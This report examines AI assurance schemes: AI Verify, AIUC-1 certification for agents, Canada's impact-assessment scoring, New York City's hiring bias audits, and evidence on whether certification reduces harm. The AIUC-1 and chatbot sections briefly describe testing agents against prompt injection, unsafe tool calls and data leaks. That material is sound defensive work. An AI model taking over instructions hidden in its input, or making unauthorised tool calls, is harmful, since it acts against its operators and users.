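Framework writers who don't want to depend on a standards committee can write the questions, tests or formulas into the framework or rule itself. Two voluntary schemes, Singapore's AI Verify and the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents, do this. Canada and New York City have done so in binding rules that require organisations to publish their results, so there is more public evidence about how those rules have worked.

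### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in May 2022 after consulting with companies such as Google, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines. It combines a list of process checks with software that tests an AI system.

For its process checks, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* divides each principle into outcomes, the processes that should lead to them, and the evidence that those processes took place. There are 17 checks for safety, 14 for accountability, six for fairness and one for explainability. An employer checking a hiring tool for fairness would work through all six and record its evidence for each.

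The software, which the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit* describes, tests fairness, explainability and robustness. Tech Jacks Solutions names the main calculations:

- For fairness, the toolkit calculates statistical parity (another name for demographic parity) and equal opportunity.
- For explainability, it uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction.
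- For robustness, it measures how far accuracy falls when someone alters the inputs slightly.

The retailer in the worked example had to ask its supplier whether the hiring tool used postcodes. A SHAP test could have shown how strongly postcodes affected the scores.

Companies run the software on their own computers and keep control of their models and data, according to the OECD. This makes testing easier for companies with trade secrets, but it also means outsiders see only the results a company chooses to share.

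Even when a framework names the tests, the employer has to decide which result matters and how large a gap to accept. Statistical parity and equal opportunity, for example, gave different answers for the earlier hiring tool. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) describes the toolkit as verifying the "claimed performance" of a system, so there is little to verify when an employer makes only minimal claims.

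There seems to be no reliable public count of AI Verify's users, or of the systems that companies changed because of its tests. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Toolkit* carries testimonials from Dell, Singapore Airlines and X0PA, a recruitment software company, but the government consulted the last two, among other companies, when it developed the framework.

### AIUC-1 certification for AI agents

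The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a private firm, publishes AIUC-1, which it calls a standard for AI agents, such as a customer service agent that can change a booking. AIUC-1 did not go through a standards body such as ISO. AWS's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies prepare for certification, counts 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls.

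Some of the controls are very specific. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* reproduces one that requires the company to have outside experts test the agent's tool calls (the instructions it sends to other software) at least every three months. The experts check whether the agent can take unauthorised actions or reach restricted information. A company that goes four months without a test has clearly failed this control.

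Certification has four main steps, according to the Cloud Security Alliance and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a certified vendor:

1. The company defines which agent the certificate will cover.
2. AIUC's team helps the company fix any gaps in its policies and technical controls.
3. AIUC tests the agent against realistic attacks. It looks for invented answers, leaked data, unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over the agent.
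4. An auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the company conforms. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* is one such audit service.

The technical tests are then repeated at least quarterly, and the operational controls are reviewed annually. Frequent testing suits agents because a supplier can change an agent's behavior by replacing its underlying model between annual audits.

Since 2026, companies have been able to combine the certificate with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on how a company protects the data it handles for customers. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, welcomes this but warns that a stronger method does not make a result credible unless the assessors are independent. That concern about AIUC-1 is fair, because AIUC writes the requirements, helps companies meet them, runs the tests and accredits the auditors. The company seeking certification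 also picks its auditor and which agent to certify, so a bank could have its help-desk agent certified and leave out the one that approves loans.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they automate administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 version, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The scoring works as follows:

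1. The department adds up its points on the risk questions, to a maximum of 169. This is the raw impact score.
2. It adds up its points on the mitigation questions, to a maximum of 77.
3. If it has at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw impact score.
4. It converts the result to a percentage of the maximum. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%.

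Higher levels bring stricter requirements for matters such as peer review and human involvement in decisions.

Suppose a department scores 90 risk points for a system that sorts benefit applications. Its level then depends on its mitigation points:

with 61 mitigation points (79%): 90 / 169 = 53%, Level III

with 62 mitigation points (81%): 90 × 0.85 / 169 = 45%, Level II

One point on a mitigation question can therefore change the department's duties. Any scheme with cut-offs has this problem, but here the cut-offs are public and the same for every department. Outsiders can also dispute the weights. For example, questions about data carry up to 55 points and questions about the impact on people up to 52, and a critic could reasonably argue that the impact on people should count for more.

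The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. A department that doesn't know an answer must select the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious on a mitigation question, but on a risk question it lets a department get a lower risk score by not knowing the answer. If the department with 61 mitigation points did not know the answers to two risk questions worth three points each, its raw score would fall to 84, or 49.7%, and the system would drop to Level II. The Treasury Board could fix this by giving unknown risk answers the highest score. As a partial safeguard, departments must repeat the assessment before the system goes into use, when they should know more.

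Departments publish their final results. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system used in employment insurance work shows a raw score of 30 and Level I, which required no peer review or public notice. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who uses such documents to understand systems that affect his clients. Voluntary frameworks rarely give affected people anything comparable.

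However, the published scores rest on the departments' own answers, and there seems to be no systematic study of how accurate those answers are. Scores from different years can also be hard to compare because the questions change. An earlier version of the tool had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the officials in charge call the tool a work in progress. Revising the questions is sensible, but readers need to know which version produced a score to interpret it.

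### New York City's impact ratio

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers in New York City that use automated tools in hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor carry out a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, set out the calculation, which auditors make by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two:

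impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and the employer interviews the 100 applicants with the highest scores.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
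|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 260 (52%) | 240 (48%) | 0.92 |
| Reach an interview | 65 (13%) | 35 (7%) | 0.54 |

The audit would report 0.92, although women are only about half as likely as men to get an interview. Even an employer that published a ratio of 0.54 would not break Local Law 144, which requires the calculation but sets no minimum. Other discrimination laws still apply. The city relied on publicity, expecting applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to choose better ones as a result.

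### How the New York law has worked

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or restaurants.

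These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Of two employers using the same tool, only one may need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one outside the law's scope, or is violating the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

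The audits that employers published showed mostly favorable results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers with poor results have a reason not to publish, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost more than the maximum penalty, which is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

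Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less at odds with the earlier finding than it seems, because an audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low. They also found serious problems with the audits themselves:

- In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.
- In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Auditors had interpreted differently which groups to include in the comparison.
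- Some auditors used invented data, including scores from a random number generator.

If the unidentified applicants resemble the others, 28% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check are below 0.8. The figure could be as high as 70% if all the unidentified applicants belong to the group in question.

The city also enforced the law poorly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's consumer and worker protection department, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment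 Decisions*, add that the department received very few complaints and did not check whether its system for receiving them worked.

The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money, more staff, and a new data analysis division. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees, though the study may reveal little about rejected applicants.

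### Faults of the method and faults of enforcement

Local Law 144's record counts against prescribing a procedure only to the extent that the procedure caused the problems. One way to identify those problems is to ask which would remain if a competent inspector visited every employer.

| Problem | Would it remain? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio covers sex and race, but not age or disability | Yes | Add groups, or require a broader impact assessment |
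| An employer avoids the law by giving the tool less formal weight | Yes | Cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants |
| The median differs from the employer's cut-off | Yes | Calculate the ratio at the cut-off in use |
| Employers covered by the law do not publish their audits | No | Create a public register and fine those missing from it |
| Complaints never reach the department | No | Test the hotline regularly |
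| Reviewers miss obvious faults | No | Train them and use a standard checklist |

Another fault of the method is that the rules let auditors pool data from several employers and jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for apparently merging all the data before calculating the ratio. An invented example shows the danger:

| Job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Lower rate / higher rate |
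|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Office | 20 of 50 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.80 |
| Both together | 60 of 150 (40%) | 60 of 150 (40%) | 1.00 |

The pooled result looks perfectly equal because most of the women applied for the office job, where they did better. The women who applied to the warehouse were half as likely as men to be shortlisted. But pooling reduces the margin of error by making the sample larger, so a good rule would require both the pooled result and the result for each job.

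Tests also go out of date. AI Verify's toolkit tests traditional machine-learning models, so a company with a chatbot needs different tests. AIUC-1 and the Canadian questionnaire are updated regularly to address this, but the updates make results harder to compare over time. New York's calculation is more durable because it depends only on who applied and whom the tool selected, whatever the technology. But as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the auditor still decides how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

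Most of these faults can be fixed, and researchers found them because the law's requirements were specific. They could count the published audits and recalculate the ratios. No one could check compliance with an instruction to manage bias in line with recognised standards in this way. Companies can also keep systems out of scope under voluntary schemes, since a company chooses which agent to certify under AIUC-1.

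### When to prescribe and when to refer

The case for referring to standards is strongest where systems vary widely and results are hard to measure. Framework writers can use the following steps to decide about a particular risk:

1. Describe the harm in a sentence and give two people some sample cases. If they disagree about which cases count, the harm is not defined well enough to prescribe a test.
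2. Look for a measure that specialists and affected people broadly accept and that an outsider could repeat.
3. Check whether the uses are similar enough for the same measure to make sense in all of them.
4. Identify who needs to compare the results, such as buyers, regulators or applicants. If nobody does, letting organisations choose their own method costs little.
5. If all these conditions hold, prescribe the measure. Specify which systems it covers, what data to use, how large the sample must be, who sets the limit and when to review the test.
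6. If they fail, refer to a named and dated standard, and require organisations to record the method they chose. If only part of the risk is measurable, prescribe a test for that part and refer to a standard for the rest.

| | Hiring tool | Customer chatbot | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm well defined? | Yes, for unequal shortlisting | Yes for leaked data, less so for bad advice | In outline |
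| Is there an agreed measure? | Mostly, as a first warning | For some attacks | Not for catastrophic risk |
| Are the uses alike? | Fairly | Only within a sector | No |
| Does anyone need to compare results? | Applicants, employers and regulators | Buyers | Regulators and the public |
| Choice | Prescribe the ratio, refer for other harms | Combine | Prescribe governance steps, leave most tests open |

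For a hiring tool, a framework should prescribe the impact ratio for each job, calculated at the employer's actual cut-off and reported with a margin of error. The ratio is a warning to investigate, since other fairness metrics can produce different results. For harms the ratio doesn't capture, such as timed questions that disadvantage people with disabilities, the framework can refer to ISO/IEC 42005.

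Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no bias audits, according to Cunningham and Witt. Illinois has a narrower rule that bans employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.

In the United States, the choice could change if the measure loses its legal support. The Office of Legal Counsel considers the federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule unconstitutional. But Allen and Timko, whose firm sells bias audits, list four states that have recently written disparate-impact liability into law in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. If the courts rejected such liability altogether, a framework writer might instead prescribe a test of how well the tool's scores predict job performance.

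For a customer chatbot, a framework can prescribe tests for data leaks and prompt injection, including how many attempts to make. The number matters because a chatbot that leaks nothing in 300 attempts could still plausibly have a 1% leak rate. Quarterly retesting, as in AIUC-1, would help keep up with new attacks. The framework can refer to ISO/IEC 23894 for harms that depend on what the company sells, such as misleading advice.

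It would make sense to specify the assessment procedure in more detail for a chatbot that can issue refunds than for one that only gives a shop's opening hours, because testers can define and count unauthorised payments. A local rule could also determine how much detail is needed, and WilmerHale reports that a New York City department has proposed a rule on AI chatbots.

It is too early to prescribe a limit for frontier models because there is no agreed measure, but a framework can still prescribe governance steps such as keeping a fixed baseline. If human uplift trials became cheap and repeatable, a regulator could prescribe the trial first, require every developer to publish its results, and use the first few years of data to set the limit.

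## Checking a claim of conformity, and whether conformity reduces harm

Outsiders usually learn from a sentence in a sales document or annual report that a company has followed a framework, whether the framework prescribes its own tests or refers to a standard. A buyer, regulator or board member then has to work out how much the company is promising. They may also want to know whether companies that keep such promises cause less harm, but most of the evidence on that comes from outside AI.

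### What the words in a claim mean

| Claim | What it means | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| "Aligned with the NIST framework" | The company sees a resemblance between its practices and the framework | Very little, unless the company lists the subcategories it applies |
| "Conforms to ISO/IEC 42001:2023" | The company believes it meets every requirement | One requirement it does not meet |
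| "Certified to ISO/IEC 42001:2023" | An outside certifier audited the management system and found that it met the requirements | A missing or expired certificate, or one for something else |

A company can honestly declare its own conformity, but conformity makes sense only for documents that contain requirements. ISO/IEC 23894 mostly gives advice, so a claim to conform to it means little more than familiarity with the document.

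ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so "certified by ISO" is always wrong. "NIST-certified" is wrong too, because the NIST framework has no official certificate, as Dhiman notes. A private firm can sell an assessment against the framework, but the result is that firm's opinion. NIST lets organisations choose which of the framework's subcategories to apply, so a useful NIST claim lists the ones the company applied, with the evidence for each.

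A claim of being "independently audited" also needs a follow-up question about what the audit involved. ACCA and EY found that people in the AI field sometimes use "audit" for any third-party evaluation, including investigative journalism.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), even a genuine ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows only that its holder has a documented, audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, not that any system is safe, lawful or fair. Suppose the supplier of a hiring tool measured a 9-point gap between two groups of applicants and accepted it because its own limit was 10 points. The supplier could deserve its certificate, and the retailer in the worked example would still be right to reject the tool.

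### How certification works

A company that wants a certificate hires a certifier, also called a certification body. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. Certifiers can sell certificates without being accredited, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's name on the certificate.

Certifiers of all management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006 as adding requirements for those that audit AI management systems. It was published in July 2025, so certifiers that issued ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before then worked without the final text. Its published contents page lists clauses on conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, the scope of certificates and complaints. Nearly half of its roughly 31 pages concern how long an audit should take. Audit length matters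 because certifiers compete for clients, and the easiest way to offer a lower price is to spend fewer days on the audit.

The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and decide whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine records to find out whether the company does what its documents describe. The company must correct any serious failure before it receives the certificate, which typically lasts three years. The auditors return each year for a shorter surveillance audit, and a recertification audit follows at the end of the certificate's term.

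Auditors sample, because they cannot examine everything. Suppose a company has 40 AI systems, has neglected the risk assessments for 4 of them, and the auditors pick 5 systems at random. The chance that they miss all 4 is:

(36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.57

If only one of a company's systems has a neglected assessment, auditors who check a random eighth of the systems will miss it seven times out of eight. Good auditors improve on this by choosing the riskiest systems first. Sampling works well for finding habits that run through a whole company, but it can easily miss one dangerous product.

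The scope of a certificate can be narrow. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS) obtained accredited certification for four AI services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. AWS reports that its first surveillance audit, a year later, produced no findings. This is useful to a Textract customer, but a customer of another AWS service would have to check whether the certificate has since been extended to cover it.

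There seems to be no reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The usual source, the ISO Survey, counts certificates from certifiers accredited by members of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), according to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey results published* (2021). GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reproduces the totals for 16 standards, including 96,709 certificates for information security (ISO/IEC 27001), but does not list ISO/IEC 42001. *LAAF* (2026) describes the evidence on adoption as thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

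Even the totals for older standards can be misleading. The count for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, rose from 837,978 in 2023 to 1,474,118 in 2024. A standard that has existed since the 1980s is unlikely to have grown by 76% in a year, so the rise more likely reflects a change in who reported their figures. A buyer therefore can't check a supplier's claim to be among the first hundred certified companies.

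### Questions to ask, in order

The order below puts cheap questions first, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Edition.** Which document does the company claim to follow, and which edition?
2. **Scope.** Which systems, offices and activities does the claim cover? The product on sale should be among them.
3. **Exclusions.** Which controls did the company leave out, and why? For ISO/IEC 42001, the answer is in the statement of applicability.
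4. **Risk criteria.** How much harm did the company decide to accept, harm to whom, and on what date?
5. **Tests.** What did someone measure to arrive at each rating, on which version, with how many people and what margin of error?
6. **Auditor and payer.** Who checked the claim, who accredited them, who chose and paid them, and what else do they sell to the company?

Certificates normally state the edition and scope, and accredited certifiers have to confirm on request whether a certificate is valid. The other answers are usually confidential. A buyer should ask for them before signing the contract, when it has the most leverage. Regulators may be able to demand them. In Texas, for example, the attorney general can respond to a complaint by requesting a system's performance metrics, known limitations and a description of how the company monitors it. Board members can ask to see the records,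 and should also ask whether anyone has ever refused to release a system because of what the records showed.

There is strong evidence that it matters who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of them, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment does not show how much the source of payment mattered by itself.

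Companies also choose and pay their ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. Accreditation provides some protection, including a rule that certifiers must not advise a client on building the management system they audit. Unaccredited consultants may not have to follow such a rule.

### A claim that fails

A hypothetical supplier writes to the retailer, "Our hiring platform is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and aligned with the NIST AI framework. Independent tests rate its bias risk as low." The retailer asks its six questions.

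| Question | The supplier's answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Edition | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 and NIST version 1.0 | Both are current, but the supplier cannot list the NIST subcategories it applies |
| Scope | "Development and support of the interview-scheduling assistant" | The tool that ranks applicants is outside the certificate |
| Exclusions | The controls on training data, because the assistant uses a bought-in model | The supplier trained the ranking tool itself, so these controls matter for it |
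| Risk criteria | "Low" means that a claim costing the supplier over $1 million is unlikely | Harm to applicants does not count |
| Tests | The tool shortlisted 18 of 60 people from group A and 13 of 60 from group B, "no significant difference" | The sample is far too small |
| Auditor and payer | An accredited certifier for the certificate; for the tests, a consultancy that helped design the tool | The testers were judging their own work |

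The shortlisting rates in the test are 30% and 21.7%, a gap of about 8 points. Using the formula in the worked example, the retailer can calculate a margin of error of about 16 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 7 points in group B's favour to 24 points against it. The test was very unlikely to detect a problem, but the supplier has presented it as evidence that there isn't one.

The supplier's certificate and test report are real, and the supplier may not have meant to deceive anyone. Its marketing department could easily have written "platform" without looking at the certificate's scope. The retailer could have ended its check after reading the scope, since a certificate for a scheduling assistant is no reason to buy a ranking tool.

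A claim worth relying on would include the version of the ranking tool, the certificate that covers that version, the number of people tested in each group, the gap between the groups with its margin of error, and who ran the test. The retailer could then compare the figures with its own limit of 5 points.

### Legal rewards for following a framework

Some legislators have tried to reward companies for following a recognised framework. The best-known case is Colorado's 2024 act, which offered companies a legal defence. According to the summary in Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a company had to both comply with a designated framework and take specified measures to discover and correct violations, so a certificate alone would not have been enough.

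No company ever used the defence. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original act had taken effect, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions from 1 January 2027 and mentions neither NIST nor ISO. An employer whose tool materially influences hiring will have to notify applicants and explain a rejection within 30 days. If a rejected applicant asks, the employer must also offer human review where commercially reasonable. Complying with these requirements is expressly no defence to a claim under another law.

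Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* points out that the legislature also removed the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Companies therefore lost the defence along with much of the liability they would have needed it for. The duty would have protected applicants by making employers look for bias before anyone complained.

Texas has had a defence in force since January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing, state agency guidelines or an internal review. Only a company relying on an internal review must also substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon interpret the clause the same way in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive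 AI Bill*. Following the Profile therefore does not give a company this defence if it never discovers the violation.

The defence can still be worth having, because the penalty for a violation that a company cannot cure is $80,000 to $200,000. It would seldom matter for a hiring tool, however, because the Texas law prohibits only intentional discrimination. An unequal effect is not sufficient proof of intent, so the retailer's 9-point gap would probably not violate the law. The law also cites the latest version of the Profile without a date, so NIST can change the conditions of the defence by rewriting the Profile.

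Elsewhere in the United States, states more often require companies to follow outside standards than reward them for doing so. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that Montana requires companies using AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers such standards. New York, like California, requires frontier developers to disclose how they deal with these standards. The survey also lists bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect companies from product liability claims if they used recognised standards.

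A company may benefit from conforming to a standard even without a special law, since courts often treat industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Fryc concludes that the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are becoming legal requirements in practice. That seems premature, because the rulings quoted in support concern other matters, such as claims against a school district and a cruise line, and one describes advisory guidelines as "not conclusive". Fryc also cites cases in which following industry standards did not establish good faith, including one where the company knew about a remaining risk and failed to warn people. An employer that recorded a large gap, called it acceptable and told nobody would be in a similar position.

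### What AI companies do after they commit

The best-known survey of AI practices in Australia is the Responsible AI Index, which the research firm Fifth Quadrant produces with sponsorship from the National Artificial Intelligence Centre. In the 2024 edition, 78% of businesses agreed with statements about responsible AI, but 29% had implemented the matching practices, according to Western Independent's *AI accountability in business* (2024). Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) reports that organisations had adopted an average of 12 of 38 practices.

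For 2025, Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 people responsible for AI in their organisations and reorganised the index around the ten guardrails of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard (*Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary*, 2025), so some of the change between the two years may come from the new questions. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025), a reprinted press release, reports that only 23% of organisations had fully implemented human oversight and that many overestimated their capabilities.

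Respondents described their own organisations, which nobody inspected. People rarely make their employer look worse than it is, so the true share with working practices is probably lower than reported. The index measures only practices, so it cannot show whether the 29% caused less harm than the rest.

Researchers have examined large developers' public promises more closely. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple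 had signed only in July 2024. The average score for model weight security was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might protect its weights very well and sensibly say little about how, and several signatories hardly develop models, so the security score probably understates what companies do. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether OpenAI would have tested its models just as thoroughly without signing anything. The scores do show that an outsider could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised.

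Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify their goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. The White House Accord of 2026 did not meet this recommendation because it left the auditor's qualifications undefined.

Conformity checks do not measure harm. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted ISO/IEC 42001. These gains mainly help the organisations themselves. No published study appears to test whether certification to ISO/IEC 42001, or use of the NIST framework, leads to fewer wrong decisions, less discrimination or fewer accidents.

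### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have studied voluntary schemes and management systems in other industries for decades. Their main difficulty is that companies choose whether to join, so those that join may already differ from those that don't. Suppose hiring tools from certified suppliers have an average gap of 4 points between demographic groups, and tools from uncertified suppliers have an average gap of 7. If the averages were 4.5 and 7.5 a year earlier, before certification, both sets of tools improved by half a point and certification did not reduce bias. The certificate would still help buyers find the better suppliers.

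The US chemical industry association adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, but in the early years no outsider checked whether they did, and the association expelled nobody for failing. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that federal law made them report. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

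Companies reported their own emissions, and members could have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) accounted more carefully for companies' choice to join and reached an even worse result, estimating that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

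The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, a voluntary scheme can help companies do what is already in their interest, but does much less to protect outsiders.

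Legally required planning can reduce pollution. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied about 31,000 manufacturing plants. Massachusetts and thirteen other US states had planning laws for toxic chemicals, though most of these laws did not require plants to carry out their plans. Plants under these laws cut their reported releases by roughly 30% more than plants elsewhere, and the effect lasted about six years. Because the states decided who had to take part, self-selection by companies is much less of a problem. But states that pass such laws may differ in other ways, and plants using small amounts of a chemical do not have to report it. Bennear later estimated that this reporting threshold could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts.

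Federal law made companies publish their emissions in both cases, so publicity alone does not explain why the planning laws did better than Responsible Care, and the legal duty to plan probably helped.

Certified management systems fall somewhere between the two, because companies choose to join but an outsider checks them. Levine and Toffel (2010) studied ISO 9001 in *Quality Management and Job Quality*. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied the environmental standard ISO 14001 in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced, in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*

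| Study | Design | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Toffel, ISO 9001 | Compared employers in California with similar ones that did not adopt the standard | Adopters were more likely to survive and grew faster; injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not | Matching cannot allow for differences missing from the data, such as better managers |
| Potoski and Prakash, ISO 14001 | Compared about 3,700 US facilities, with a statistical correction for which ones join | Joining improved compliance with environmental regulations | The correction rests on assumptions that are hard to test |
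| Viswanathan and colleagues, OHSAS 18001 | Compared injury records at certified US workplaces with those at similar uncertified ones | Safer workplaces were more likely to certify, and certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by a further 20% | Employers record their own injuries |

The safety study is the most encouraging because it found separately that buyers could use the certificate to identify safer workplaces and that workplaces became safer after getting it. By contrast, ISO 9001 is about consistent quality, and its clearest benefits went to the business, with only a small effect on injuries. Certified companies seem to improve mostly at what the standard requires them to manage.

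### How far this carries over to AI

ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure with ISO 45001 and the current editions of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, and many certifiers audit against all four. The standard probably has some effect, since a company that has never listed its AI systems or made anyone responsible for them is likely to find some problems while preparing for the audit. The evidence on workplace safety suggests that a modest reduction in harm is possible.

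Conformity with an AI framework may reduce harm less than conformity with OHSAS 18001 did. Workplace injuries are visible and usually cost the employer something, whereas wrongly rejecting a job applicant costs the employer little. In this respect AI discrimination is more like pollution, where Responsible Care failed, than like workplace accidents. Voluntary management is more likely to work for harms that cost the company money, such as a chatbot leaking the company's trade secrets or issuing refunds by mistake.

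AI systems also change faster than most factories, often between a certifier's annual visits. Regulators have long inspected factories for pollution and safety, but many uses of AI have no government inspector to check them after an audit. Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with rules that the government was already enforcing, so their result may partly depend on that enforcement.

These studies provide almost no guidance on catastrophic risk from frontier models, because they depend on counting harms before and after a company joins. The finding about auditors in Gujarat is probably more relevant, because it concerns how people behave when the organisation they are judging pays them. The developers that signed the Accord will choose their own auditors.

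This evidence suggests that an accredited certificate with the right scope is a moderately good sign about a supplier's management but a weak sign about its product. The certificate gives a buyer reason to ask for the test results but does not replace them. Regulators can expect a legal duty to assess, with checks on the assessors, to reduce harm more than encouraging companies to get certified would.

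Better evidence on hiring tools would not be hard to collect. Suppliers obtain certificates in different years, so researchers could compare changes in impact ratios at newly certified suppliers with changes at suppliers that certify a year or two later. Because both groups chose to certify, this would remove much of the difference between suppliers that certify and those that don't. The audits that employers publish under New York's Local Law 144 could supply some of the ratios, but the audits would have to improve first.
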